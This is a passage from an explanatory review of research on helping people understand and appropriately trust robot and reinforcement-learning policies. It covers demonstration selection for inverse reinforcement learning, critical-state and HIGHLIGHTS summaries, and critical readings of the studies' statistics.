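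That number probably overstates the effect. The researchers came up with the count after seeing the answers it was meant to explain. They also correlated it with group averages for each question, which hides differences between individuals and usually makes a correlation stronger. The idea needed a test with new participants.

For that test, the researchers changed the program to cover every strategy. It chooses examples as before until no remaining example would noticeably raise the probability of the true weights, then adds the most informative example of each strategy it hasn't yet shown. The eight strategies include merging and driving straight on when the other vehicle isn't involved. They recruited 63 people and kept 53. One group saw examples from the new program, which used the best approximate model, and the other saw one random example of each strategy.

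The new program did better than the original random examples (p = .049). The random examples that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than the original ones (p = .159). Huang concludes that coverage and a good model of the viewer both help, and that combining them works best.

The evidence for this is thin. The p-value of .049 is barely significant, and Huang acknowledges that it isn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The groups were also recruited in separate rounds, so they may have differed in other ways. Testing whether the viewer model adds anything to coverage would have required comparing the two new groups directly. One did significantly better than random examples and the other didn't, but their p-values could differ in this way even if the two groups had performed almost equally well.

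The published test of coverage across all four groups also contains an error. The 2017 paper reports F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = .07, but an F of 1.82 corresponds to a p-value of about .18. Huang's thesis chapter, which draws on both the 2017 paper and the 2019 journal version, repeats these numbers. The 1.82 may be a t-value, which is the square root of F in a test like this, and the p-value would then be correct. The effect is not significant either way.

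In 2016, Huang, Held and colleagues had already proposed combining coverage with a model of imperfect inference, in a short workshop abstract titled *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*.

### Remembering examples instead of inferring weights

If people worked out the car's weights and predicted its behaviour from them, they wouldn't need to see every strategy. Huang suggests that they also rely on memory. In a new merging situation, they may recall what the car did in earlier ones and expect something similar. Psychologists have found that people use remembered examples this way when they sort things into categories.

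Huang built a hybrid model that estimates how likely a viewer thinks a path is, once from the weights the viewer has inferred and once from the examples they remember, and uses the lower estimate. In this model, someone who has never seen the car merge behind another vehicle will not expect it to, even if the weights they have inferred strongly favor doing so.

The five models based only on inferred weights had correlations of .34 to .40 with people's confidence ratings, and the model based only on memory reached .40. The hybrid improved on this, with correlations of .40 to .61 depending on which inference model it included, but the ratings came from the same experiments that had suggested the hybrid. Other explanations are also possible. For example, people may first decide which strategy the car will use and only then consider its exact path.

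Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found further evidence that people don't always reason from rewards. They compared examples chosen for viewers who use IRL with examples chosen for viewers who use *imitation learning*, which means predicting an action directly from what the agent did in similar states. People used different methods in different contexts, and examples that matched the method they were using could improve their predictions of the agent's actions.

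This makes it harder to tell from the car experiment whether people understood the reward function. All six test situations involved merging, braking or tailgating, the same classes that supplied the informative examples. A person with a good memory could do well on them without knowing how the car weighs speed against distance. They would have some policy alignment but little feature alignment, and their predictions might fail in a kind of traffic they had never seen. The experiment also used only one set of true weights, so it didn't test whether the method would work equally well for a timid car.

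### What the method takes for granted

The program assumes that the viewer knows which five features matter. When Huang tested this assumption, simulated viewers who ignored either acceleration or turning learned much less. To a viewer who ignores acceleration, slamming on the brakes is no worse than slowing down gently, so some of the car's choices make no sense. In half of the teaching examples, the car's path was not the best one for the features these viewers considered, so an exact viewer would reject even the candidate with the right trade-offs among those features.

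When the simulated viewers ignored acceleration, the examples chosen for a deterministic, Euclidean viewer worked best, as they had with real people. Huang thinks the human participants may also have overlooked acceleration. They watched the car on a screen, whereas a passenger would feel it brake.

Simulated viewers who considered an *extra* feature learned as well as those with the correct list of features. But Huang ignored the weight they gave the extra feature when scoring them. A real passenger who wrongly believed that the car's reward function penalizes turning could pass this test and still be surprised by a sudden lane change.

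The method also requires a car that acts optimally. If the car brakes late by mistake, a viewer who assumes every action is deliberate will conclude that its reward function gives little weight to keeping its distance from other vehicles. Robots that learn by imitation or reinforcement learning often don't act optimally under any single reward function, so there may be no consistent set of weights to teach. For such robots, Huang instead showed people critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

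Finally, the program assumes that everyone starts with no preconceptions about how the car drives. Participants in each group saw the same examples in the same order, regardless of what they expected beforehand or concluded along the way. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticizes methods that select important states because they too ignore what people already believe. A passenger who expects an aggressive car learns little from watching it cut in front of someone, and would learn more from seeing it brake and merge behind.

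## A delivery robot that accounts for what the viewer already believes

Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, choose demonstrations according to what a viewer expects to see. Their main example is a simulated delivery robot that must decide when to go around mud. Their program estimates what the viewer believes, works out which route the viewer would expect, and looks for a situation in which the robot takes a different one. They developed the program from a method designed for an ideal learner, who draws every valid conclusion from a demonstration and forgets nothing.

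### The fewest demonstrations for an ideal learner

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach such a learner how a robot behaves everywhere. A learner can never work out the exact weights from behaviour, so they accepted any weights that make the robot's policy optimal. They call the set of these weights the policy's *behaviour equivalence class*, which is the same as the consistent reward set described earlier. A single demonstration also has an equivalence class, the set of weights that make the demonstrated route optimal. This class is usually larger, because one route involves only a few of the robot's choices.

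In one of their examples, a robot crosses a grid of six squares, one of them grey, to reach the top left corner. From one starting square, its route shows only that grey is no better than white. When it starts in the top right corner, it takes a longer route to avoid the grey square, and this one demonstration reveals as much about the weights as the whole policy does.

Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

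1. Compute the robot's best policy and list every limit it places on the weights. Each limit comes from comparing an action the robot takes with one it could have taken instead.
2. Delete any limit that already follows from the others.
3. Work out which of the remaining limits each possible demonstration would reveal.
4. Add the demonstration that reveals the most new limits, and repeat until the set covers them all.

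Step 4 is a *set cover* problem: finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. As with the car's examples, choosing greedily may use more sets than necessary, but the program continues until every limit is covered. An earlier method tested random points to estimate how much of the space of weights was left. On 20 random grids, with ten million points, it took almost three hours on average, and the learner still had the wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT took about a second and reduced that to 0.7%. SCOT also showed about twice as many actions, because the earlier method had stopped too soon.

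People gained much less from SCOT. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three small grid worlds and asked them to predict the robot's route in new situations. Those who saw the demonstrations SCOT chose got 61% right, while two other groups, who saw the same number of less informative demonstrations, got 65% and 67%. With only 18 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that SCOT helped. People also rated its demonstrations as the least informative.

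In a second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per grid world, the demonstrations' appearance mattered more. Some people saw demonstrations that had little clutter and differed as little as possible from one to the next, so that the cause of a change in behaviour stood out. They got 45% of the hardest tests right, against 31% for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar scenes. The order of the demonstrations made almost no difference, even when the researchers reversed it to run from hardest to easiest. Lee and colleagues suspected that their measure of how much a demonstration reveals was wrong for human viewers, because it compared the robot's route with alternatives that people would never think of.

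### What the mud reveals

In the delivery example, the robot loses 3 points for going through a patch of mud and 1 point for each step. A patch lies on its direct route, and the robot takes two extra steps to go around it. An onlooker can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps.

To turn this into mathematics, the program compares the features of the two routes:

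w · (features of the robot's route − features of the alternative) ≥ 0

The robot's route crosses one fewer patch of mud than the alternative but takes two more steps, so −w_mud + 2·w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2·w_step. The true weights, both negative, satisfy this because −3 is less than −2. On a graph with one weight on each axis, w_mud = 2·w_step is a straight line through the origin. The demonstration rules out all weights on one side of the line, and the remaining region is called a *half-space*. With three features, the boundary is a plane instead of a line.

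The robot then comes to two patches of mud, where avoiding them would take four extra steps. This time it drives through. If the direct route crosses only one patch, the robot loses 3 points for the mud, but would have lost 4 on the detour. (It would lose 6 by crossing both, so it would go around.) The penalty for mud must therefore be at most the penalty for four steps, or w_mud ≥ 4·w_step.

Only the proportions of the weights matter, and each set of proportions corresponds to a direction on the graph, so an angle can measure what a viewer still doesn't know. A viewer who assumes only that the robot is penalized for each step starts with half a circle of possible directions.

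| What the viewer has seen | Cost of mud, in steps | Directions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything, even a reward | 180° |
| Only the robot driving through mud | At most 4 | 166° |
| Only the two-step detour | At least 2 | 27° |
| Both | Between 2 and 4 | 13° |

Seeing the robot drive through the mud rules out the same 14 degrees for every viewer. That is less than a tenth of the possibilities for a viewer who has seen nothing else, but more than half of those left for one who has just watched the robot take a detour.

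This is because they expected different routes. Someone who thinks mud is harmless expects the robot to drive straight through. When it does, the expected and actual routes are identical, so the inequality above becomes 0 ≥ 0, which rules out nothing. Someone who has seen the robot avoid mud may expect it to do so again, however long the detour. The direct route surprises them and shows that there is a limit to how far the robot will detour to avoid mud.

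Standard IRL doesn't account for what the viewer expected. It compares the robot's route with ones where the robot takes one different action and then continues as well as it can. Near the two patches, this produces a route that avoids mud at one point and drives through it at another, which no fixed weights would lead to. The method can therefore rely on comparisons that wouldn't occur to viewers and miss the long detour they had in mind.

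### Choosing a demonstration the viewer wouldn't predict

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced those alternatives with routes that a viewer might expect. A *counterfactual* here is a route the robot could have taken but didn't. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Take the range of weights that the viewer might currently believe in, and draw a sample of beliefs from it.
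2. For every possible demonstration and every sampled belief, plan the route that a viewer with this belief would expect.
3. Compare each expected route with the robot's actual one, and turn any difference into a half-space.
4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the range of beliefs by the largest factor.
5. Remove the weights it rules out, then draw a new sample from what is left.

The program stops when no demonstration would shrink the range further. In the mud example, it would begin with the two-step detour, which shrinks the range by a factor of almost 7. Driving through mud would shrink the range by a factor of only 1.1 if shown first, but by a factor of about 2 if shown after the detour.

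Huang and colleagues' program for the car also kept track of a viewer's beliefs, but it used the same 1,000 candidates throughout. The delivery robot's program draws a new sample each time, which lets it make finer distinctions as the range narrows. But it still assumes a very attentive viewer, because it combines the half-spaces from all the sampled beliefs, as if one person had held all those expectations and learned from each surprise.

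The robot in the experiment had a third feature, a reward for recharging its battery, so the researchers also tried introducing the features gradually. The program first taught the penalty for mud relative to steps, then the reward for recharging relative to steps, and finally situations that involve all three. Teachers call this kind of temporary support *scaffolding*.

### How hard is it to predict a route?

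Before comparing teaching methods, the researchers needed tests of known difficulty. In 2021, they had measured difficulty by the size of a route's equivalence class, the set of weights that lead to the same route. If that set is large, a person can predict the route with only a rough idea of what the robot wants. The 2022 version also accounts for what the viewer believes, by measuring the overlap between the weights that produce the correct route and the weights the viewer still considers possible.

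Suppose a viewer has learned that crossing a patch of mud loses the robot as many points as taking between two and four steps. In a new situation, the robot can cross two patches in a row or take two extra steps to avoid them. A viewer with any belief in that range would predict the detour, so the test is easy. If the choice is instead between three patches and eight extra steps, the robot will still take the detour, because it would lose 9 points in the mud and only 8 going around. But a viewer who thinks a patch is equivalent to two and a half steps would predict the opposite. Only about half of the beliefs in the range lead to the right prediction.

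In the 2022 experiment, the measure was a good guide to how hard people found the tests. They predicted 86% of routes correctly on easy tests, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones, and their confidence also fell as the tests became harder. The simpler measure from 2021 produced a similar pattern (89%, 68% and 36%), so these results don't show that including the viewer's beliefs made the measure more accurate.

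### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online for this experiment and analysed data from 212. Each person learned about a robot in three grid worlds. One was the delivery world. In another, the robot received different penalties for crossing two kinds of tile, and in the third it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step. The researchers showed mud, skateboards and everything else as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on prior beliefs about them, but they told participants which features mattered.

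The researchers divided participants into four groups, and the program chose demonstrations differently for each group. After watching five to seven demonstrations, participants predicted the robot's complete route in six new situations.

| Alternatives the program considered | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
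| Standard IRL | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Routes a viewer might expect | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Routes a viewer might expect | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taken together, the two groups whose demonstrations accounted for the viewer's beliefs did better on hard tests (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%). The method had no significant effect across all the tests, and its advantage on hard tests was only just significant (p = .048).

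The researchers suggest that the early demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. A program that always picks the most surprising demonstration may leave a beginner confused about the basics. But in the table, the whole loss on easy tests came from the group that wasn't introduced to the features gradually. The program would have needed fewer demonstrations for this group than the other groups saw, so in two of the three worlds the researchers had it pick demonstrations that gave only 70% of the maximum gain. This adjustment may have caused part of the loss.

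Introducing features gradually had no measurable effect when the researchers averaged over both ways of choosing demonstrations. Three features may be too few for gradual introduction to matter. The group that got both changes scored best on hard tests, though the four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. That group also reported the most mental effort, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 in every other group.

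### Testing viewers and correcting their mistakes

These demonstrations were fixed in advance. The program updated an imaginary viewer's beliefs but never checked whether the real viewer had understood. If someone missed what the two-step detour was meant to show, the later demonstrations that built on it were likely to confuse them.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the teaching. A lesson about mud might contain one demonstration that sets a lower limit on the penalty for crossing it and another that sets an upper limit. The viewer then predicts the robot's route in a new scene. If the answer is wrong, the program shows the correct route beside it, gives a simple demonstration aimed at that mistake, and sets another test. Anyone who fails again gets more tests, with feedback, until they succeed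 and can move on to the next lesson.

This required a new model of the viewer. The 2022 program permanently removed any weights that a demonstration ruled out, so it had no way to represent someone who watched the robot avoid mud and then predicted that it would drive through. The new program uses a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible beliefs ("particles"), each with a number that says how plausible it is. After a demonstration or a test answer, it updates these numbers:

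new plausibility ∝ old plausibility × p(belief | limit)

p is the same for every belief within the limit and falls exponentially with distance beyond it. A belief that the viewer ought to have given up becomes implausible, but it can recover if their answers support it. The program regularly replaces implausible particles with copies of more plausible ones, and starts again if the viewer's answers contradict nearly all of them. A robot that learns from a person can use a similar model to track what its teacher thinks it has learned.

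The study compared three kinds of teaching, with 68 people in each group. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third had the full programme with extra help. The researchers measured *regret*, or how much less reward a person's predicted route would earn than the robot's actual route. Regret averaged 0.42 for demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full programme, which is 43% lower than for demonstrations alone. Most of the improvement came from the harder of the two grid worlds, which had the skateboard. Regret there fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

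This is the clearest success among the delivery robot experiments, but it doesn't show that adapting to each viewer caused the improvement. The full programme was not significantly better than tests with answers alone. The group that saw only demonstrations also had no practice in predicting routes, which the final tests required. The typical person in each group had the same number of demonstrations and tests, but people in the full programme who kept making mistakes received more, so some of the benefit may have come from extra practice.

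People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .41), even though the full programme was better at teaching. This may be because each person experienced only one kind of teaching and had nothing to compare it with. People did rate their understanding lower for the robot that was harder to understand, giving themselves 3.34 out of 5 for the skateboard world and 3.90 for the delivery world.

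In the skateboard world, people who got tests and answers but no extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than those who got no tests. Several of them asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which a mix of demonstrations requested by people and demonstrations chosen by the program gave the best results.

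### Do people infer weights or copy what they saw?

A program that tracks a viewer's beliefs about the robot's weights is useful only if the viewer has such beliefs. A person who relies on imitation, and expects the robot to do what it did in a similar scene, may never consider how much weight the robot gives to avoiding mud.

Lage and colleagues tested this with 147 people and two tasks. In one, an agent chose among four combinations of two drugs for simulated HIV patients, whose condition appeared as a bar chart of six disguised blood measurements. In the other, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Each person saw a set of examples chosen either for a viewer who infers rewards or for one who imitates. They then predicted nine further actions and described how they made their predictions.

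In the HIV task, 78% of people described imitating in some way, such as finding the example whose chart looked most similar, and only one person described reasoning about rewards. People predicted correctly 45% of the time when shown examples chosen for imitators, but only 33% of the time when shown examples chosen for reward inference, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These results make sense because planning from rewards requires knowing what each action will do, and few people could tell how a drug would change six blood measurements.

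In the grid, where the effect of each move is obvious, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Participants who described inferring rewards got 66% right, while those who described imitation got 27% right, but it made no difference which examples they had seen. Some participants also thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colours mattered.

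The delivery robot and similar robots operate in grids, which favours reward inference. In the 2021 experiments, Lee and colleagues sorted participants' comments in the same way. About 32% of comments resembled reward inference after two or three demonstrations, and 68% after five. Seeing more examples may encourage people to look for the reason behind a robot's behaviour. However, all participants had learned from the tutorials that the score depended on weighted features, which probably encouraged them to work out the weights.

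*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* provides stronger evidence because it required 25 people to write explanations during the lessons, instead of collecting optional comments afterwards. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robot's routes better. Such reasoning may help, or people who are good at these puzzles may just tend to reason this way.

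### Showing what the robot would not do

Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, argue that the field has paid too little attention to how people learn concepts. They reviewed 35 papers using two theories from psychology and education. *Analogical transfer theory* holds that people understand something new by comparing it with something familiar. *Variation theory* holds that they recognize what matters about a concept by seeing some things change while others stay the same. It recommends four stages:

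- **Repetition:** everything stays the same. The viewer watches the robot repeat one delivery.
- **Contrast:** only the thing to be learned changes. The viewer sees robots with different weights on the same muddy street.
- **Generalization:** the thing to be learned stays the same and everything else changes. The viewer sees one robot on many streets.
- **Fusion:** everything changes, as it does in real life.

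None of the 35 papers followed this sequence. Huang and colleagues, for instance, began with generalization by showing people one driving style in varied traffic, and never showed them a different style in the same traffic. The delivery robot's lessons also skip contrast. The program chooses a demonstration because it differs from the route it estimates the viewer expects, but the viewer never sees that expected route. If the estimate is wrong, the demonstration may seem unremarkable.

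A contrasting example would show the alternative on the screen. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) quotes Serena Booth as saying that people "need to see negative examples to understand what the robot is not". The review contains no experiment that tests this advice on robots. Classroom evidence supports the theories. For example, students learned more from statistics problems that had the same structure but different superficial details.

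*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* did try negative examples, using the lessons from the closed-loop work. One group predicted routes as before, a second also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong routes came from the errors that Lee and colleagues' participants had made most often, such as cutting through mud because they thought the penalty for it was smaller than the penalty for two steps. Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned about a day later for another test.

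Neither writing explanations nor seeing wrong routes had a significant effect on either test. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly overnight while the other group got slightly worse, which the thesis interprets as a sign of better retention. But with only eight to twelve people left in each group, differences this small would often arise by chance. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have seen the robot's mistake without thinking about why it was a mistake.

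## Showing critical states so that people trust a policy the right amount

Unlike the car and the delivery robot, many robots don't act optimally under a known reward function. For example, a car that has learned to drive by trial and error stores its policy in a neural network, and it may handle heavy traffic but fail in a much simpler situation. Supervisors interfere needlessly if they trust the car too little, and may notice a mistake too late to correct it if they trust the car too much.

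In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people how a robot acts in *critical states*, the moments when its choice of action matters most. On an empty highway, a car can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or drift a little to one side without consequence. The state becomes critical if a vehicle in front slams on its brakes, because the car then has to slow down at once. Passengers usually get only a summary statistic, such as a million miles without an accident, and can't tell from it which situations the car still handles badly.

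### Measuring how much a choice matters

One definition of a critical state uses the agent's action values:

gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

A state s is critical if the gap between the highest and the average expected reward of the actions available in it exceeds a chosen threshold. The gap is the reward the agent would expect to lose by picking an action at random instead of taking the best one.

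A car might have three possible actions. On an empty road, their values are 10, 9.8 and 9.7, which average 9.83, so the gap between the best value and the average is about 0.17. Behind a braking car, slowing down still has a value of 10, but keeping its speed has a value of −40 and accelerating has a value of −50. The average is now −26.7 and the gap is about 36.7, more than 200 times as large.

The other definition uses the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how unpredictable its choice of action is:

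H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks every action equally often. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is *below* a threshold.

This definition needs a policy that acts unpredictably when little is at stake. Ordinary training often doesn't produce one. An agent that cares only about its score learns to take the action worth 10 every time, even if the alternative is worth 9.8. Its entropy is then close to zero everywhere, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which trains the agent to maximize the expected total of

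R + α·H

The number α sets how much weight randomness gets relative to reward. The best policy for this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q also includes future bonuses for randomness. With an α of 1, the imaginary car on the empty road would choose its three actions 39%, 32% and 29% of the time. Its entropy would be 1.09, just short of the maximum of 1.10. Behind the braking car, it would slow down practically every time, and its entropy would be almost zero.

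In their experiments, the researchers used action values because a policy can earn the randomness bonus by varying its commands without changing what it does. For example, if a simulator treats every left-steering command beyond a certain limit as the same full turn, the policy can choose randomly among those commands and seem to have no preferred action, even though it always turns hard left.

### From 10,000 moments to ten

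A car meets the same kinds of danger again and again, so a simple list of its most critical states would be repetitive. The program makes a more varied selection:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 time steps and calculate the gap at each one.
2. Keep the 10% of states with the largest gaps.
3. Sort these 1,000 states into ten clusters of similar states.
4. Show the most critical state in each cluster, along with what the policy does there.

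The program judges how similar two scenes are by comparing the activity they produce in the neural network's last hidden layer, just before the network outputs an action. Two scenes therefore count as similar if the network processes them similarly, even if they look different to a person.

Because the method keeps the top 10% of states instead of using a fixed threshold, every policy gets ten "critical" states, even one for which only three or four choices matter much.

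### What a supervisor can learn

When the robot is running, the right response depends on whether the supervisor and the robot agree about what is critical.

| Supervisor considers the state critical | Robot treats the state as critical | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the robot in control, because its choice hardly matters |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the robot in control, having already seen and approved what it does in such states |
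| Yes | No | Take control |

A supervisor who hasn't seen the robot's critical states can't tell whether it is prepared for a dangerous moment. Seeing them is especially useful because the robot learned a maximum-entropy policy, which acts almost randomly when its action values are close together. If the robot fails to recognize a danger, it may respond almost randomly.

The states can also expose three errors before anyone uses the robot:

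- **A missing critical state:** the car doesn't treat a red light as critical.
- **A false critical state:** the car treats it as critical to slow down when the vehicle in front is still far away.
- **A wrong action:** the car recognizes that the moment matters but does the wrong thing.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy treats stopping as critical at red lights, at crosswalks with a pedestrian and at empty crosswalks. One person might refuse to ride in it, because there is no need to stop at an empty crosswalk. Another might accept the ride but watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, because none of the critical states includes one.

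### How people reacted to errors in Pong

The researchers first tested these reactions with Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They recruited 72 people online and divided them into six groups. Five groups each saw a different hand-made set of critical states. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, one included a mildly false critical state, one included a more seriously false one, and one showed a wrong action. The sixth group was told only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control. Participants had agreed beforehand that only two of the six were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle.

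People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < .0001 for each). They also took control more often in some situations. A missing or false state did not significantly worsen any of these three ratings. People who saw these errors took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but this could easily be due to chance (p = .11). With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

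Trust can also be too low. Almost half of the people in the group with the correct set still chose to take control, even though they had watched the policy do the right thing in states like the two critical situations. The question was hypothetical and there was no penalty for intervening, so they may simply have preferred to be safe.

People may want to intervene because they distrust an agent or because the stakes are high. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked 20 students about their experience with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on five tasks. On four tasks, their trust in the agent exceeded their wish to approve its actions. On the fifth, which involved drafting emails, their wish to approve its actions was much stronger than their trust, apparently because the agent could take an irreversible action without asking.

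### Two cars with similar crash rates

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. One was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average, while the other was stopped after 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. These rates alone give little reason to prefer either car, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple situations that the other handled, and at least two of its ten critical states were false.

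The study had sixty participants in three groups. One group saw each car's critical states, another saw randomly chosen states, and the third watched each car drive for a minute. All participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to take control of each car in nine new situations, seven of them critical.

Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse car than from the better one (p = .001). They also agreed more with the better car about which states were critical (p = .01). They rated the better car higher on trust too, but these differences were not significant.

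The evidence from the take-over ratings is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The analysis used 840 answers from 60 people, who each judged two cars in seven situations. It allowed for some people being more inclined to take control in general, but not for a person liking or disliking one particular car, which would affect all seven of their answers about it. The study also compared only one pair of policies, and another poorly trained car might have had ten sensible-looking critical states.

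### Calibration or reassurance?

People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control of either car than people in the other two groups. Unlike the first effect, this one is not clearly good.

Suppose people rated how likely they would be to take control of each of two cars. Those who watched a minute of driving gave both cars 3.5, while those who saw critical states gave the better car 2.5 and the worse one 3. The half-point difference would show calibration, since the cars really do differ in ability. The lower ratings for both cars would show that seeing critical states also reassured people, which would be appropriate only if those who watched the driving had been too cautious.

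The drop may have been justified with the better car, but it could be dangerous with the worse one, which failed in at least two of the seven critical situations. A well-informed supervisor would take control where the car fails and leave it alone where it drives well. The main analysis combined all seven situations, so it can't show whether people intervened in the right ones. It supports the claim that critical states helped people tell the two cars apart, but not that people trusted either car the right amount.

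### Dangers that never appear

The method's main weakness is that it relies on the robot's own estimates. If a car hasn't learned that a pedestrian in the road matters, its action values in that situation will be close together, so the program won't select the situation to show. To catch the problem, the viewer has to notice that it is missing from a set of reasonable scenes.

The Pong results suggest that people are not good at this, even in a game with very few kinds of critical state, and traffic has far more. A scene can also be missing for different reasons. The car may not recognize the danger, the program may have put the scene in a cluster with a more critical one, or the car may not have encountered that danger during the 10,000 steps.

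Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is very demanding for users, who must know the task well and correctly guess which other states the robot treats as critical. They suggest modelling how people make these guesses and showing more states, critical or not, to correct wrong ones. They also leave open what to do with a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't trust such a policy, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

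### HIGHLIGHTS and its video summaries

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a similar method for a different purpose, helping people judge how capable an agent is. The program makes a short video of the agent's most important moments. It measures a state's importance by the difference between the best and *worst* action values. Later studies with Ms. Pac-Man used the difference between the best and *second-best* values, because the game offers several redundant joystick moves that agents ignore and that always have low values.

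These measures can disagree, as the imaginary car shows if it can also escape the braking vehicle by moving into a free lane.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Braking car ahead, no free lane | 10, −40, −50 | 36.7 | 60 | 50 |
| Braking car ahead, free lane | 10, 9.5, −50 | 20.2 | 60 | 0.5 |

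When a lane is free, the car has two good options and one terrible one. A measure ranks this moment as important if it includes the terrible option, but not if it compares only the two good ones.

HIGHLIGHTS runs 50 simulated games and keeps a list of the five most important moments so far. It saves a clip of each moment, including what happened just before and after. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps the video from filling up with similar clips, such as five nearly identical escapes. It compares each new moment with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important.

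Amir and Amir tested the videos with three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a game about eating pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched videos of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf and earned a bonus for picking the better player.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If 60% of choices were correct with random clips, about 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were also 12 times as high as with clips of the agent's first moments of play. Those clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV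 as with random clips. People also did clearly better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS when choosing between the two weakest agents.

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped them choose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they felt no more confident than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realize what it leaves out.

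They also point out that a poorly trained agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. If one agent has learned that something is dangerous, its estimates could then reveal that another agent has not. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds other reasons to show a state besides a large difference in action values.

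Summaries can also make it hard to compare agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different quality can produce similar summaries if they act alike at the most important moments. It may then help to show where their choices differ, as *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) does for an agent before and after retraining.

### Later tests of summaries

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on Ms. Pac-Man agents controlled by neural networks. Each of the 133 participants made three choices between pairs of agents. People who saw the important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV got 2.1 choices right on average, compared with 1.63 for those who saw typical moments (p = .014). Guessing would give 1.5. Two other groups saw the same clips with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most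 influenced the agent. In these groups, the advantage of seeing important moments was smaller and not significant. The maps didn't significantly improve people's choices either, and most participants never mentioned them when explaining their answers.

Huber and colleagues use people's choices between two agents to measure appropriate trust, which they define as trust that matches a system's true capabilities. But choosing the better agent shows only that a person can rank the two. Someone could correctly pick the better of two bad drivers and still trust that driver too much. Asking people when they would take control fits the definition better, if the researchers know where the agent fails and check the answers for each situation.

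More recent studies have compared videos with written descriptions. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to summarize an agent's behaviour from a log of what the agent saw and did during 50 attempts to unlock a door. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any agent. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than people who watched the video.

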